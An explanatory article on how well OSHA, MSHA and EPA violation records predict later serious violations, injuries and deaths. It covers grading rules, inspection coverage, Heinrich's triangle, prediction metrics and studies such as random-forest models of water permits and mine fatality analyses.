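# Environmental and Workplace-Safety Violation Histories as Predictors of Serious Violations

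## Inspection records and what they are used to predict

A violation history consists of all the breaches that a regulator has recorded against a plant or firm up to a given date. Many are minor, such as a missing label, a late report, or a discharge slightly over its limit. Regulators and researchers study them mainly to see whether they help predict serious violations or fatal accidents. The same question arises about AI developers, whose small departures from their own safety commitments can also leave a record.

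Much of the US research uses records from three federal agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most private workplaces, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) covers mines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers pollution. The agencies differ in how they grade violations and how often they inspect. Inspection frequency matters more than grading when judging how informative a clean record is.

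### OSHA's grades

When an OSHA inspector finds that an employer broke a rule, the agency issues a citation and classifies the violation. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, its instructions to staff, defines a violation as serious if there is a substantial probability that it could result in death or serious physical harm, unless the employer did not know of the condition and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

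The probability in that wording is the probability of grave harm once an accident has happened. An inspector identifies the kind of accident the rule exists to prevent, works out the worst injury that could reasonably follow, decides whether that injury amounts to death or serious physical harm, and checks what the employer knew or could have known. The likelihood of the accident doesn't affect the grade, but it later enters the "gravity" score that OSHA uses to set the fine. So an unguarded floor edge 30 feet up is a serious violation where employees work beside it, even if they are unlikely to fall. Loose debris on a floor usually is not, because a person who trips on it will probably only be bruised. If the debris includes broken glass, the grade can change, since a deep cut that needs stitches counts as serious physical harm.

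The other-than-serious grade is below this one and covers conditions that directly affect safety and health but whose most likely result would be less severe than death or serious harm. It is OSHA's version of a minor violation, which is a breach that a regulator ranks below its serious grades.

The remaining grades concern the employer's conduct. A willful violation involves intentional disregard of the law or plain indifference to employees' safety, and OSHA does not have to show malice. One example in OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* is an employer who knows that unguarded power presses have already caused amputations and near misses (hazardous events that injured no one) and has done nothing. A repeat violation is the same as, or substantially similar to, one that OSHA has cited the employer for before. Failure to abate means that the employer has not corrected a condition after a citation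 for it. Under the manual's penalty chapter, the penalty for failure to abate grows by the day, up to 30 times the daily amount.

Some violations are classified partly by the employer's history. Repeat violations and failures to abate both require an earlier violation, and the manual lists repeated citations without corrective action among its examples of willfulness. Past violations are also one of the four factors in setting a fine, along with gravity, the size of the business and the employer's good faith. A study that used past violations to predict repeat violations or large fines would therefore succeed partly by definition.

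The number of citations can also differ from the number of hazards. Inspectors may group several violations into one item and rate it by the most serious, which can hide minor violations within a serious one. They also cite a hazard only if they can document that employees had access to it, normally within the six months before the citation.

### How rarely OSHA looks

OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025, down from 34,625 the year before. Of the 2025 inspections, 13,962 were programmed inspections, which the agency schedules by plan, mostly under "emphasis programs" for known hazards such as falls, silica dust or chemical processing. The other 16,311 were unprogrammed, including 6,664 that followed complaints, 6,079 that followed referrals and 909 that followed a death or catastrophe.

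Unprogrammed inspections usually happen because someone has already noticed a problem or been harmed, so long records partly reflect vocal employees or recent injuries. Programmed inspections are closer to neutral, but they don't cover a random sample of employers either, because OSHA targets dangerous industries.

Most workplaces get neither kind of inspection. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions that campaigns for stronger enforcement, publishes a yearly count of inspectors. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports the latest count as 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces. At present staffing, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace it covers once, up from 84 years in 1991. Published totals vary, partly because they date from different years and partly because many states run their own programs in OSHA's place.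 OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, an older overview, lists about 1,850 inspectors and more than 8 million worksites. By either count, each inspector has several thousand workplaces to cover.

An employer with no violations on file has usually not been inspected. Sometimes the reason is legal, since each year Congress adds a clause to OSHA's budget that may bar inspections of small employers in industries it considers low-risk. *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports November findings by the Labor Department's inspector general that nearly 500 inspections over 14 months may have broken this restriction. OSHA then reviewed 27 of the files. Four inspections met none of the permitted exceptions, and officials attributed the other 23 to coding errors. Because these files were already suspect, they can't be used to estimate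 an error rate for the whole database, but they show that inspection records can have the wrong code for the kind of employer inspected.

The practical remedy is to ask for the number of inspections as well as the number of violations. A lack of violations is evidence that a plant is well run if inspectors have made three thorough visits, but not if they have never visited.

### Mines

The Mine Act requires MSHA to inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, whereas an OSHA inspection is "possible but not certain", as Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) note in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*. States cannot substitute their own programs. Every established mine should therefore have an inspection record, and one with no citations means that inspectors came and found nothing to cite.

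MSHA's main label for serious violations is "significant and substantial", which it applies when the hazard behind a violation is likely to result in a serious injury or illness. OSHA's "serious" grade does not depend on how likely an accident is. A researcher who pools the two as "serious violations" is therefore mixing hazards that inspectors consider likely to cause serious harm with hazards that would cause serious harm if an accident occurred.

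MSHA also rates the negligence behind each mine citation as low, moderate, high or reckless disregard. The top two ratings reflect what the law calls an unwarrantable failure to comply. Yorio and colleagues explain that, when assigning them, MSHA considers whether the operator acted deliberately, knew or had reason to know of the violation, and had broken the same standard before. At mines too, then, past violations affect how new ones are rated.

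MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) counts 87,372 citations and orders at 12,568 mines in fiscal year 2025, or about seven per mine, and 18 percent of them were significant and substantial. Inspectors spent more than ten times as long at the average coal mine (224 hours) as at the average metal or nonmetal mine (21 hours). Coal mines also had about nine times as many citations each, but much of that gap may be due to the extra inspection time. MSHA's online calculator adjusts for inspection time by reporting significant and substantial violations per 100 inspection hours.

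Mines must also report accidents, whether or not anyone was hurt. The accidents listed in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) include unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery, failures of hoisting equipment and the entrapment of a worker for 30 minutes or longer. Operators also report their employees' working hours every quarter. Hours worked measure exposure, the amount of activity that could produce harm, and without such a measure a large safe mine can look worse than a small dangerous one.

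### Polluters

Most of the record on water pollution comes from plants' own reports. Under the Clean Water Act, a facility that discharges through a pipe into surface water needs a permit that limits what it releases, and it must test its discharges and report the results, typically every month. Based on these self-reports, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) found in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* that 60 to 75 percent of facilities are out of compliance in any year, so a violation of the kind most plants commit does little to distinguish a bad plant from an ordinary one.

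The EPA calls the most serious class of Clean Water Act violations significant noncompliance. A facility can fall into this class by exceeding a limit four times within two consecutive quarters, however small the exceedances. Two exceedances in that period are enough if they are more than 40 percent over the limit for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen, or more than 20 percent over for toxic pollutants such as most metals.

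Facilities can also be classed as in significant noncompliance for failing to submit a report within 30 days of its due date, which is a far more common reason. About 20,000 facilities, some 30 percent of those with permits, were in significant noncompliance in fiscal year 2018. By Benami and colleagues' counts, roughly three quarters of these had missing reports and only a fifth had excess pollution. The proportions depend on the kind of permit. Among large dischargers with individual permits, pollution cases slightly outnumbered missing reports, 503 to 472. More than 10,000 of the missing-report cases arose under general permits, which cover many similar facilities at once. The EPA did not yet require states to forward those reports, so some of the facilities may have submitted reports that their states did not pass on.

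The EPA's air program has its own label, "high priority violator," for air polluters that the agency has marked for stricter enforcement. The label applies to the polluter rather than to a single violation.

### Three outcomes

People ask a violation history to predict three different things, and success with one does not carry over to the others.

Later violations are the easiest outcome to predict, because the same inspectors apply the same rules in both periods. But a district with stricter inspectors or more frequent visits will record more violations at a plant in both periods, so past violations will appear to predict later ones even if the plant is no more dangerous than its neighbors.

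Injury counts do not depend on an inspector's judgment, but most of them come from employers. According to Occupational Health & Safety, the inspector general's earlier audit found that an average of 59 percent of establishments failed to submit their required yearly injury reports to OSHA between 2016 and 2020, and that OSHA could not tell which establishments had to file. Employers reported nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses for 2024, but the AFL-CIO estimates that the true total in private industry was 5.0 to 7.5 million, according to EHS Today. A careful firm that records every injury may therefore look worse than a careless one that does not.

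Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than injuries, and they are usually what people care about most. But they are rare. Traumatic injuries killed 5,070 workers in 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000. Disasters are rarer still. Fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants are the subject of a separate discipline, process safety, because they involve different equipment and different failures from everyday injuries. A plant's low rate of sprains may therefore be a poor guide to the condition of its pressure vessels.

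### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor incidents predict serious ones comes from Herbert Heinrich, who analyzed about 50,000 incidents in the 1930s and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. The 300:29:1 ratio forms a triangle when drawn with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore describe this triangle as one of the longest-lasting theories in occupational safety, and it is the basis for much of the collecting and reporting of minor incidents.

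The triangle contains two claims. The first is that minor events outnumber major ones and precede them. The second is that both have the same causes, so removing the causes of minor events will also prevent major ones.

Critics have attacked both. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio, and he defined "major" and "minor" so loosely that the work is hard to repeat. The safety writer Fred Manuele objected that deaths and severe injuries often come without any warning from lesser incidents. Yorio and Moore add that earlier ratios came from pooled figures for many establishments, so it is unclear whether they hold inside any single one. For example, a company might have a warehouse where all the sprains occur and demolition sites where all the deaths occur. The company's totals could form the expected triangle, but counting sprains in the warehouse would not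 help predict the next death.

Minor events could help predict serious ones even if the two have no common cause, because badly run plants may have more of both. In that case, fixing the problems that cause twisted ankles would prevent those injuries but leave a fatal explosion as likely as before. Researchers have since used mine records to test whether minor events precede serious ones, and studies of whether the two share causes have reached conflicting results.

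A violation history is also one step further from a death than the events in Heinrich's triangle, because a citation usually records a condition or practice, such as a missing guardrail, that may not yet have caused an accident.

### Measuring how well a record predicts

Four measures recur in this literature, and one hypothetical table can illustrate them all. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 plants to look for serious violations. Before the visits, someone marks every plant with three or more past minor violations.

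| | Serious violation found | None found | All plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more minor violations | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Fewer than three | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| All plants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the outcome is before anything is known about the particular plant. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent.

The hit rate is the share of inspections that find the kind of violation sought. If the agency had visited only the 200 marked plants, it would have found serious violations at 50 of them, a hit rate of 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent for plants chosen at random. But it would have missed half of the 100 plants with serious violations, because those 50 had fewer than three minor ones.

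The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Odds are the number of cases with the outcome divided by the number without it, so they are 50 to 150, or 1/3, for the marked plants and 50 to 750, or 1/15, for the others. The odds ratio is therefore 5. The probabilities are 25 percent and 6.25 percent, so a marked plant is four times as likely to have a serious violation, not five. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare but can differ widely when it is common.

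The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears where the outcome follows than where it does not. Half of the plants with a serious violation had the mark (50 of 100), against a sixth of the plants without one (150 of 900), and 1/2 divided by 1/6 is 3. Its use is in updating a judgment about a single plant:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The base rate of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 1 to 3, which is the 25 percent in the table. The likelihood ratio for not having the mark is 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 0.6, which lowers the probability from 10 percent to 6.25 percent. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 0.6, or 5. It compares marked plants with unmarked ones, while a likelihood ratio adjusts the base rate. Studies mostly publish odds ratios, but calculating the probability for a particular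 plant from an odds ratio also requires the base rate and the share of plants with the mark.

Deaths are especially hard to predict from inspection records because their base rate is so low. MSHA recorded 28 deaths at 12,568 mines in fiscal year 2025. Even if each happened at a different mine, only about one mine in 450 had a death that year. Suppose that a bad record had a likelihood ratio of 3 for deaths, the same as the mark in the invented table. Even then, only about one in 150 mines with bad records would have a death in a year.

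## Predicting later serious violations

Serious violations are far more common than deaths, so a violation history is more likely to predict them. The most detailed data are on water pollution, because plants report their own test results. Benami and colleagues used more than 270 million of these results to predict which of 40,594 permits would be in significant noncompliance for excess pollution in the last three months of 2019. They left out missing reports, so their results cover only pollution.

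The EPA wanted such predictions because it aimed to halve the rate of significant noncompliance between 2019 and 2022 and hoped to reach plants before they became significantly noncompliant.

### A model of water permits

Benami and colleagues simplified the official definition to require either two large exceedances (beyond the 40 or 20 percent threshold) or four of any size for any one pollutant over two quarters. This label matched the EPA's records in 92 percent of cases. Because four small exceedances are enough to count as a serious violation, some of the link between minor and serious violations in these data follows from the definition.

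The model uses 27 facts about each permit, 18 of which come from the plant's own record. Of those 18, eight are the permit's official compliance status in each of the previous eight quarters. Five summarize the latest quarter's test results, including the number of exceedances and the number of large ones. The other five are forecasts of the same quantities for the coming quarter, extrapolated from each pollutant's past readings. The remaining nine facts describe the plant itself, including its capacity, its owner, the type of permit it holds and whether it treats sewage.

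Benami and colleagues used these inputs in a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts permits with a series of questions, such as whether a plant had more than one large exceedance last quarter and, if so, whether it was in significant noncompliance a year ago. This continues until each group consists mostly of violators or mostly of compliant plants. A single tree tends to pick up accidental patterns in the data. A forest reduces this problem by growing each tree on a different random sample of permits and considering only a few randomly selected inputs at each question. The researchers grew 500 trees, with five inputs available at each question. A permit's predicted risk is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a violator. The researchers trained the forest on outcomes from July to September 2019 and tested it on outcomes from October to December.

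The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violator gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen compliant plant, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The cutoff of three or more past minor violations in the earlier hypothetical table has an AUC of 0.67.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when a model raises many false alarms. The base rate here was 9 percent, so calling every plant compliant would have been right 91 percent of the time. The model was right 95 percent of the time. The hit rate is more informative. Of the 1,392 permits that the researchers selected as riskiest, 97 percent were in violation. The odds of a violation were about 32 to 1 for permits on that list, compared with about 1 to 10 for all permits. That is a likelihood ratio of around 300, which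 few warning signs reach.

### Violations carried over from the previous quarter

The label for October to December depends on readings from July to December. According to the paper's appendix, the model's inputs include the actual readings from July to September, so the readings for half of the period that determines the label were already known.

Suppose a plant exceeded its nitrogen limit by 50 percent in July and again in August, then complied fully for the rest of the year. It still counts as a violator for October to December, because the two-quarter window contains two large exceedances. If the model predicts this, it is scored as correct, although the plant had no violations in those months. Benami and colleagues acknowledge the effect. A permit that was in significant noncompliance last quarter, and has not resolved its violations, will still be in significant noncompliance next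 quarter, which is why the previous quarter's status had so much predictive power.

The paper doesn't report how many of the model's successes came about this way. But the model's hit rate stayed high until it had found about half of all violators, then dropped sharply. This may be because roughly half of the violators had already met the definition by the end of September and the model had to forecast the rest, though there may be other reasons.

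A list of plants that have already broken the rules badly enough to qualify is useful for follow-up, but the EPA wanted to prevent new cases. A fairer test would exclude every permit whose July to September readings already met one of the triggers, then check how well the model ranked the rest. Alternatively, researchers could predict a permit's status two quarters ahead, so that no reading served as both input and outcome.

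It is also unclear how much compliance history contributes by itself, because Benami and colleagues did not test a model that used only that history. According to the qualitative ranking in their appendix, the previous quarter's status was highly predictive, the forecasts added valuable information, and fixed characteristics such as permit type mattered much less. Since the forecasts also come from past readings, nearly all of the model's predictive power seems to come from the plant's own record.

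But that record includes discharge measurements as well as violations. If a plant's nitrogen discharge gradually rises from 70 to 95 percent of its limit, the plant has no violation on file, but the increase suggests that it may later exceed the limit. Regulators rarely have such measurements for workplace hazards, so the AUC of 0.93 is a poor guide to how well citations alone could predict serious violations.

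Inspections are a test with less carryover because a visit can produce new information. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) estimated that choosing water inspections by predicted risk could detect over seven times as many violations. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab, in *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, reports an 82 percent increase in detected hazardous-waste violations.

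### Do the same plants keep violating?

In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) followed 1,001 large industrial plants from January 2000 to May 2006. They too counted pollution violations only if they were significant noncompliance. About 3.1 percent of the plants were in violation in any given month, and about 33 percent were at least once during the period.

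Those two figures imply that violations were heavily concentrated in a minority of plants. If every plant had faced the same 3.1 percent chance each month, regardless of its past, about 91 percent (1 − 0.969⁷⁷) would have had at least one violation in the 77 months. Instead, two thirds had none, and the rest averaged about seven each.

Clustering could mean that the same plants repeatedly fall into violation, or that each period of violation lasts a long time. The definition of significant noncompliance covers several months of readings, so a single period may be counted as several monthly violations. Chance alone could produce the 33 percent figure only if the average period lasted about six months, which is long but possible because the definition can cover that many months. Industry also matters, since chemical plants had more violations than others.

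Rainfall provides some independent evidence. Shimshack and Ward classed plants with at least four months of violation as frequent violators, and found that rainfall predicted violations only at the other plants. They take this to mean that accidents and other chance events explain many of the violations at mostly compliant plants, which suggests that frequent violators have more lasting problems. The evidence is only suggestive, because frequent violators are a smaller group, which also makes a rainfall effect harder to detect.

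Shimshack and Ward classified plants by their violations over almost the same years that they analyzed, so their results show persistence but do not test whether past violations predict later ones. They treated a plant's type as fixed because most of the plants had operated under similar rules for decades. But they accept that new managers or equipment can change it, so someone judging a plant today should give less weight to violations that predate such a change.

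Both water studies rely on plants to report their own violations honestly. Shimshack and Ward think this is reasonable for large industrial plants. Most fines for pollution violations are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, whereas falsifying records can lead to prison. Statistical studies of reported discharges also have not found evidence of systematic cheating.

### Returning after a clean period

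One way to separate relapses from long spells is to check whether plants that have left the serious class later return to it. The EPA calculated such return rates for years, and its *Reevaluation of the Use of Recidivism Rate Measures* (2008) describes the method. For fiscal year 2005, the agency checked whether all the facilities that had left significant noncompliance (for air, high priority violator status) during fiscal year 2003 returned to it under the same program within 24 months. The return rates were 44 percent for water, 26 percent for air and 12 percent for hazardous waste.

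Whether 44 percent is high depends on how common significant noncompliance is among all plants. In fiscal year 2018, about 30 percent of permit holders were in significant noncompliance, including those with missing reports. Wang, Sobien and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying water effluent violations and enforcement impacts using causal AI*, cite an EPA figure for 2022 of 9 percent of about 46,000 facilities. A 44 percent return rate over two years would be unremarkable if the base rate was near 30 percent a year, but if it was near 9 percent, past violators were far more likely than others to end up in significant noncompliance. Neither figure comes from the right years or covers quite the same facilities, so the return rate alone doesn't show how much a past violation raises the risk.

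Another problem with the air and waste rates is that the EPA usually needs an inspection to discover a relapse. It therefore dropped facilities with no recorded return and no inspection during the two years. Suppose 100 facilities leave the serious class, inspectors catch 12 of them returning, and 40 of the others get no inspection. The EPA's method gives a rate of 12 in 60, or 20 percent. Even if inspectors miss nothing at the facilities they visit, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 52 percent, depending on how many of the 40 returned. Inspectors also concentrate on facilities they suspect, so those left in the calculation are probably not typical.

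These rates exclude the most persistent violators, the plants that never leave significant noncompliance. The EPA stopped formally reporting the measure in fiscal year 2003, partly because the rate could change when the agency changed how it chose inspections, even if plants behaved the same.

Random inspections would solve much of this. The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces minimum-wage and overtime laws, already uses them, according to the EPA's report. Each year the division randomly picks 68 firms it has acted against in the past five years and inspects them fully. It found 72 percent in compliance in fiscal year 2005 and 76 percent in 2006, so about a quarter had relapsed or never improved. With so few firms, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

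The same report summarizes an unpublished 2005 study by Andrew Miller, who followed companies instead of single plants. Of the companies that the EPA pursued through administrative cases between 1970 and 1997, 19 percent faced another enforcement action within two years, compared with 22 percent of those it took to court. The EPA tends to reserve court for worse offenders, but harsher penalties there may have lowered their repeat rate and narrowed the gap.

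For air polluters, some of the persistence in high priority violator status comes from how the status is defined. A plant keeps the status until it has resolved all its outstanding violations, so a year in that status may reflect one slow repair. A history of violations could also make a plant more likely to receive the status, since the EPA's criteria have included violations by chronic offenders.

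Missing information can have the opposite effect. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a study of air enforcement, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer count plants of unknown status as compliant. Their appendix says EPA staff told them that a plant's status is coded as unknown when an inspection is overdue and nothing points to a violation. The choice is defensible, but it gives a plant that breaks the rules unobserved a clean history in the data. When an inspector finally visits and finds a violation, the record shows no earlier ones, so past violations look less useful for prediction than they are.

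More recent water data cover many more plants. Wang and colleagues used pollution violations from 2008 to 2022 to measure each facility's trend and identify facilities with severe and recurring violations. They also mapped clusters of violations and found that Ohio stood out for pollutants overall and West Virginia for priority pollutants. Their mapping formula uses the number of violations in each state, not the number per plant, so a state with many permits can stand out even if its plants are no worse than those elsewhere.

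### Whether a violation occurs and how large it is

All of these studies treat serious violations as a yes-or-no outcome, which hides large differences in size. Benami and colleagues ranked the 1,590 individual permits in significant noncompliance that recorded nitrogen discharges in fiscal year 2018 by how far they exceeded their limits. The less severe half accounted for only 1.8 percent of the total exceedance, measured in percent over the limit, while one permit accounted for about 40 percent. If the EPA had brought the less severe half back into compliance, it would have met its goal of halving the number of violators in this group but removed almost none of the total exceedance.

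To predict amounts, the researchers combined all of a permit's exceedances into one score. They divided each exceedance, in percent over the limit, by the threshold for its type of pollutant:

overage = (sum of conventional exceedances ÷ 40) + (sum of toxic exceedances ÷ 20)

A plant that is 60 percent over its nitrogen limit and 50 percent over its lead limit scores 60/40 + 50/20 = 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. Lead adds more to the score despite the smaller exceedance because its threshold is 20 percent rather than 40.

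This score and the yes-or-no label can give very different results. Four nitrogen readings that are each 4 percent over the limit put a plant in violation, but its overage is only 0.4. A single lead reading 1,000 percent over the limit gives an overage of 50 but meets neither of the study's triggers. The EPA's full criteria also cover discharges that could seriously harm water quality or health, so the agency might still list a plant with that lead reading.

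Benami and colleagues then trained another random forest on the same 27 inputs to predict overage, and used each model to pick 1,392 permits.

| Permits chosen by | Share in serious violation | Average overage |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted violation status | 97% | 116 |
| Predicted amount | 87% | 210 |

The two lists shared about half of their permits, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the other 700 or so on each. Among those, choosing by amount lowered the hit rate by about 20 percentage points and raised the average overage by nearly 190. An agency that judged the models by hit rate alone would pick the first model and miss many of the largest exceedances.

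Amounts are hard to predict precisely. The model's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 240, only a sixth lower than the 288 from guessing the average for every permit. A few extreme values caused most of the error, which fell to 117 without the top 3 percent of outliers. Still, the model was good at finding large polluters even when it misjudged the amounts. The permits it picked had an average overage of 210, compared with about 14 across all permits in the quarter before. This is better evidence of predictive ability than the AUC of 0.93, because the overage outcome covers only the quarter being predicted, with nothing carried over from earlier quarters.

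One model may be able to predict both whether a violation will occur and how large it will be. *Beyond Yes or No* (2025), a study of rule violations in business processes, trained models on both tasks together. These models predicted the size of violations better than existing methods and were about as good at predicting whether one would occur. It is unclear whether this would work as well for pollution, where a handful of plants account for most of the total.

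Even a perfect prediction of overage would not predict harm. A plant that discharges 150 units against a limit of 100 gets the same score as one that discharges 1,500 against a limit of 1,000, although the second plant's excess is ten times larger. The score also does not account for who lives nearby. The permits chosen by amount happened to be in more crowded areas, averaging nearly 700 people per square mile, compared with about 400 for those chosen by status.

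## Predicting deaths, with size and inspections held equal

Deaths depend partly on how much work a site does, so a large mine can have more deaths than a small one even if it is safer. Large mines also tend to have more citations, because inspectors have more to look at and spend longer there. Citations could therefore seem to predict deaths even if they were unrelated to how dangerous a mine is. A fair test compares employers of similar size that inspectors have examined about equally.

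### Citations and later deaths at OSHA workplaces

Companies that hire contractors often screen them on their safety records. Liu, Mendeloff and colleagues tested three common screening measures: violations of OSHA standards, a recent death, and the rate of injuries and illnesses that led to lost working time. Their summary appears in *NOIRS 2008 Abstracts* (2008), a collection of conference papers from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency for workplace safety research.

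They ran 11 analyses on OSHA inspection records and injury data. Some samples were national and others came from Pennsylvania alone. Most of the analyses used regression to estimate how one factor relates to an outcome while holding industry, number of employees and trends over time equal.

| Earlier record | Later fatal accidents in construction | Later fatal accidents in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
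| Serious violations | Probably more | No clear relation |
| Recent death | Fewer | Probably fewer |
| Lost-workday injury rate | No relation | No clear relation |

The researchers themselves say "probably" about serious violations. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so nobody can convert it into a likelihood ratio and apply it to a particular contractor. With 11 analyses and several predictors, an occasional result could also be due to chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the evidence on noncompliance "is less certain, but can support its use".

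The construction result, if real, would reflect how a firm runs its sites rather than one hazard that nobody fixed. Building sites are temporary, so most of a builder's earlier violations will have happened somewhere other than the site of a later death.

A recent death predicted fewer deaths over the next two years, perhaps because it makes a firm pay more attention to safety, and the researchers advise against holding a past death against a contractor. Injury rates predicted later injury rates, at least for firms with more than 50 employees and over periods of up to three years, but they did not predict deaths. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) similarly found no discernible association between the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths in 17 years of data covering trillions of hours of work. TRIR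 is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked.

In 2009 the consultancy ORC Worldwide released *Metrics to Predict Contractor Safety Performance*, which appears to be the full version of Liu and colleagues' work. According to a summary in the trade magazine ISHN, *Research offers you tools & metrics to improve contractor safety* (2009), the report concluded that lost-workday rates, compliance with OSHA standards and deaths all had predictive value, which varied by industry and by the severity of the case. A company that read only this summary could easily make the mistake of rejecting a contractor for a recent death, although such firms had fewer deaths afterward, or of choosing one for its low injury rate in the hope of avoiding deaths.

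Violations can also explain only some deaths. In *The Role of OSHA Violations in Serious Workplace Accidents* (1984), Mendeloff found that violations had contributed to between 13 and 19 percent of 645 deaths in California. An inspector visiting the day before each accident could have spotted only about half of those violations, so detectable violations contributed to roughly 40 to 60 of the deaths, or 6 to 10 percent. In many of the other cases, a bad record might still have pointed to a badly run firm, but even an inspection the day before would not have produced a citation for the hazard that killed someone. These figures are decades old and come from one state, so they are only a rough guide to the proportion today.

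### Citations and later deaths at mines

Mines should be the best place to study this question, because MSHA inspects all of them and operators report their employees' hours. But few studies relate mine deaths to earlier citations. When Yorio, Willmer and Haight examined mine enforcement in 2014, they could find only one earlier study of how it related to injuries. They also studied injuries, and estimated that more enforcement was associated with a reduction of between almost zero and 18 percent. That estimate is more about the effect of enforcement than about how well citations predict injuries.

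Two other works come closer. *Machine Learning Classification Models for More Effective Mine Safety Inspections* describes an attempt to sort mines by their recent citations and other characteristics, and then predict which would have a death or a serious disabling injury within 12 months. It calls existing knowledge of which inspection findings point to serious accidents "limited". Its abstract gives no accuracy figures. Milam (2023), in *Identifying hazardous patterns in MSHA data using random forests*, tried to predict from single violations whether an accident would follow within 35 days and whether it would be fatal.

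Because almost no violations precede an accident, Milam adjusted the sample to balance missed accidents against false alarms. This can help a model learn what precedes an accident, but it changes the share of violations that do. For example, if half the violations in an adjusted sample preceded accidents, a model could be right about 80 percent of the violations it flagged there but only a few percent of those it flagged in unadjusted data. Her abstract reports potential for improving mine safety but doesn't give this percentage for unadjusted data.

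Morantz, Glickman and colleagues made the most thorough forecasts in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements* (2012). They started with roughly 300 facts about each mine, including its past violations, inspections and injuries, and used decision trees to select the 20 to 30 most useful. They put these into a model in which the importance of each fact could change gradually from quarter to quarter. They fitted the model to data from 1983 to September 2010 and used it to forecast the last three months of 2010.

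They ranked mines in two ways: by predicted injury rate per hour worked, and by expected number of injuries, which is the predicted rate multiplied by the mine's usual hours. They compared both rankings with a simple benchmark, each mine's own average over the previous four quarters.

The model mostly predicted injuries better than the benchmark did, but for deaths, its ranking by predicted rate did worse than the benchmark and worse than picking mines at random. Morantz and colleagues think this was probably a statistical fluke, since by their count only 34 of 11,025 mines had a death in the test quarter. They call deaths a "noisy" signal and suggest that MSHA target traumatic injuries, which are more common than deaths and less prone to underreporting than injuries in general.

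The ranking by expected number did much better on deaths. But that number is the predicted rate multiplied by hours, and the predicted rate was no help by itself, so most of the success probably came from hours. In effect, the ranking favored large mines because they have more deaths, which MSHA could have known without looking at any violations.

### How much of the prediction is size

Accounting for hours worked can change which mines appear more dangerous, as MSHA's national figures show. In fiscal year 2025 there were 5 deaths at 886 coal mines and 23 at 11,682 other mines, so coal had almost three times as many deaths per mine. But the average coal mine also had about three times as many miners. Per 200,000 hours worked, MSHA reports 0.0085 deaths in coal and 0.0105 elsewhere, so by this measure coal was slightly safer that year. Even these industry-wide rates are unstable, and a year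 earlier the coal rate was nearly double the rate at other mines.

Yorio and Moore did the most detailed work on hours worked, following 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether minor incidents precede deaths. They used injuries and near misses as predictors, not citations, so their results don't show how well a violation history predicts deaths. But they do show how much the apparent link between minor incidents and deaths can shrink once mine size is taken into account.

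The outcome was a "fatal event", a year in which a mine had at least one death, and there were 668 of them. Yorio and Moore counted a disaster that killed 29 people as a single event, which kept it from dominating the results. They compared what happened in the year before a fatal event with what happened in the year before a death-free year.

| Incidents in the previous year | Average per mine: death followed / no death | Average per 200,000 hours: death followed / no death |
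|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Injuries with lost or restricted days | 5.48 / 0.53 | 3.62 / 1.70 |
| Other reportable injuries | 2.66 / 0.26 | 1.44 / 0.87 |
| Near misses | 1.76 / 0.12 | 1.21 / 0.18 |

Mines that later had a death had about ten times as many injuries as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. The gap in near misses was much larger, at nearly sevenfold per hour worked.

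Yorio and Moore next used logistic regression, which suits outcomes that either happen or don't. For each kind of incident, they fitted:

log odds of a fatal event this year = B₀ + B₁ × (number of incidents last year)

The odds ratio for one more incident is e raised to the power B₁. Another model included all four kinds of incident and the logarithm of hours worked.

| One more of these last year | Odds ratio by itself | Odds ratio with hours and other incidents held equal |
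|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Considered alone, one more disabling injury is associated with 6.63 times the odds of a death the next year. With hours and the other incidents held equal, the odds are 1.37 times as high. With the same adjustment, the associations in the two middle rows nearly disappear, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

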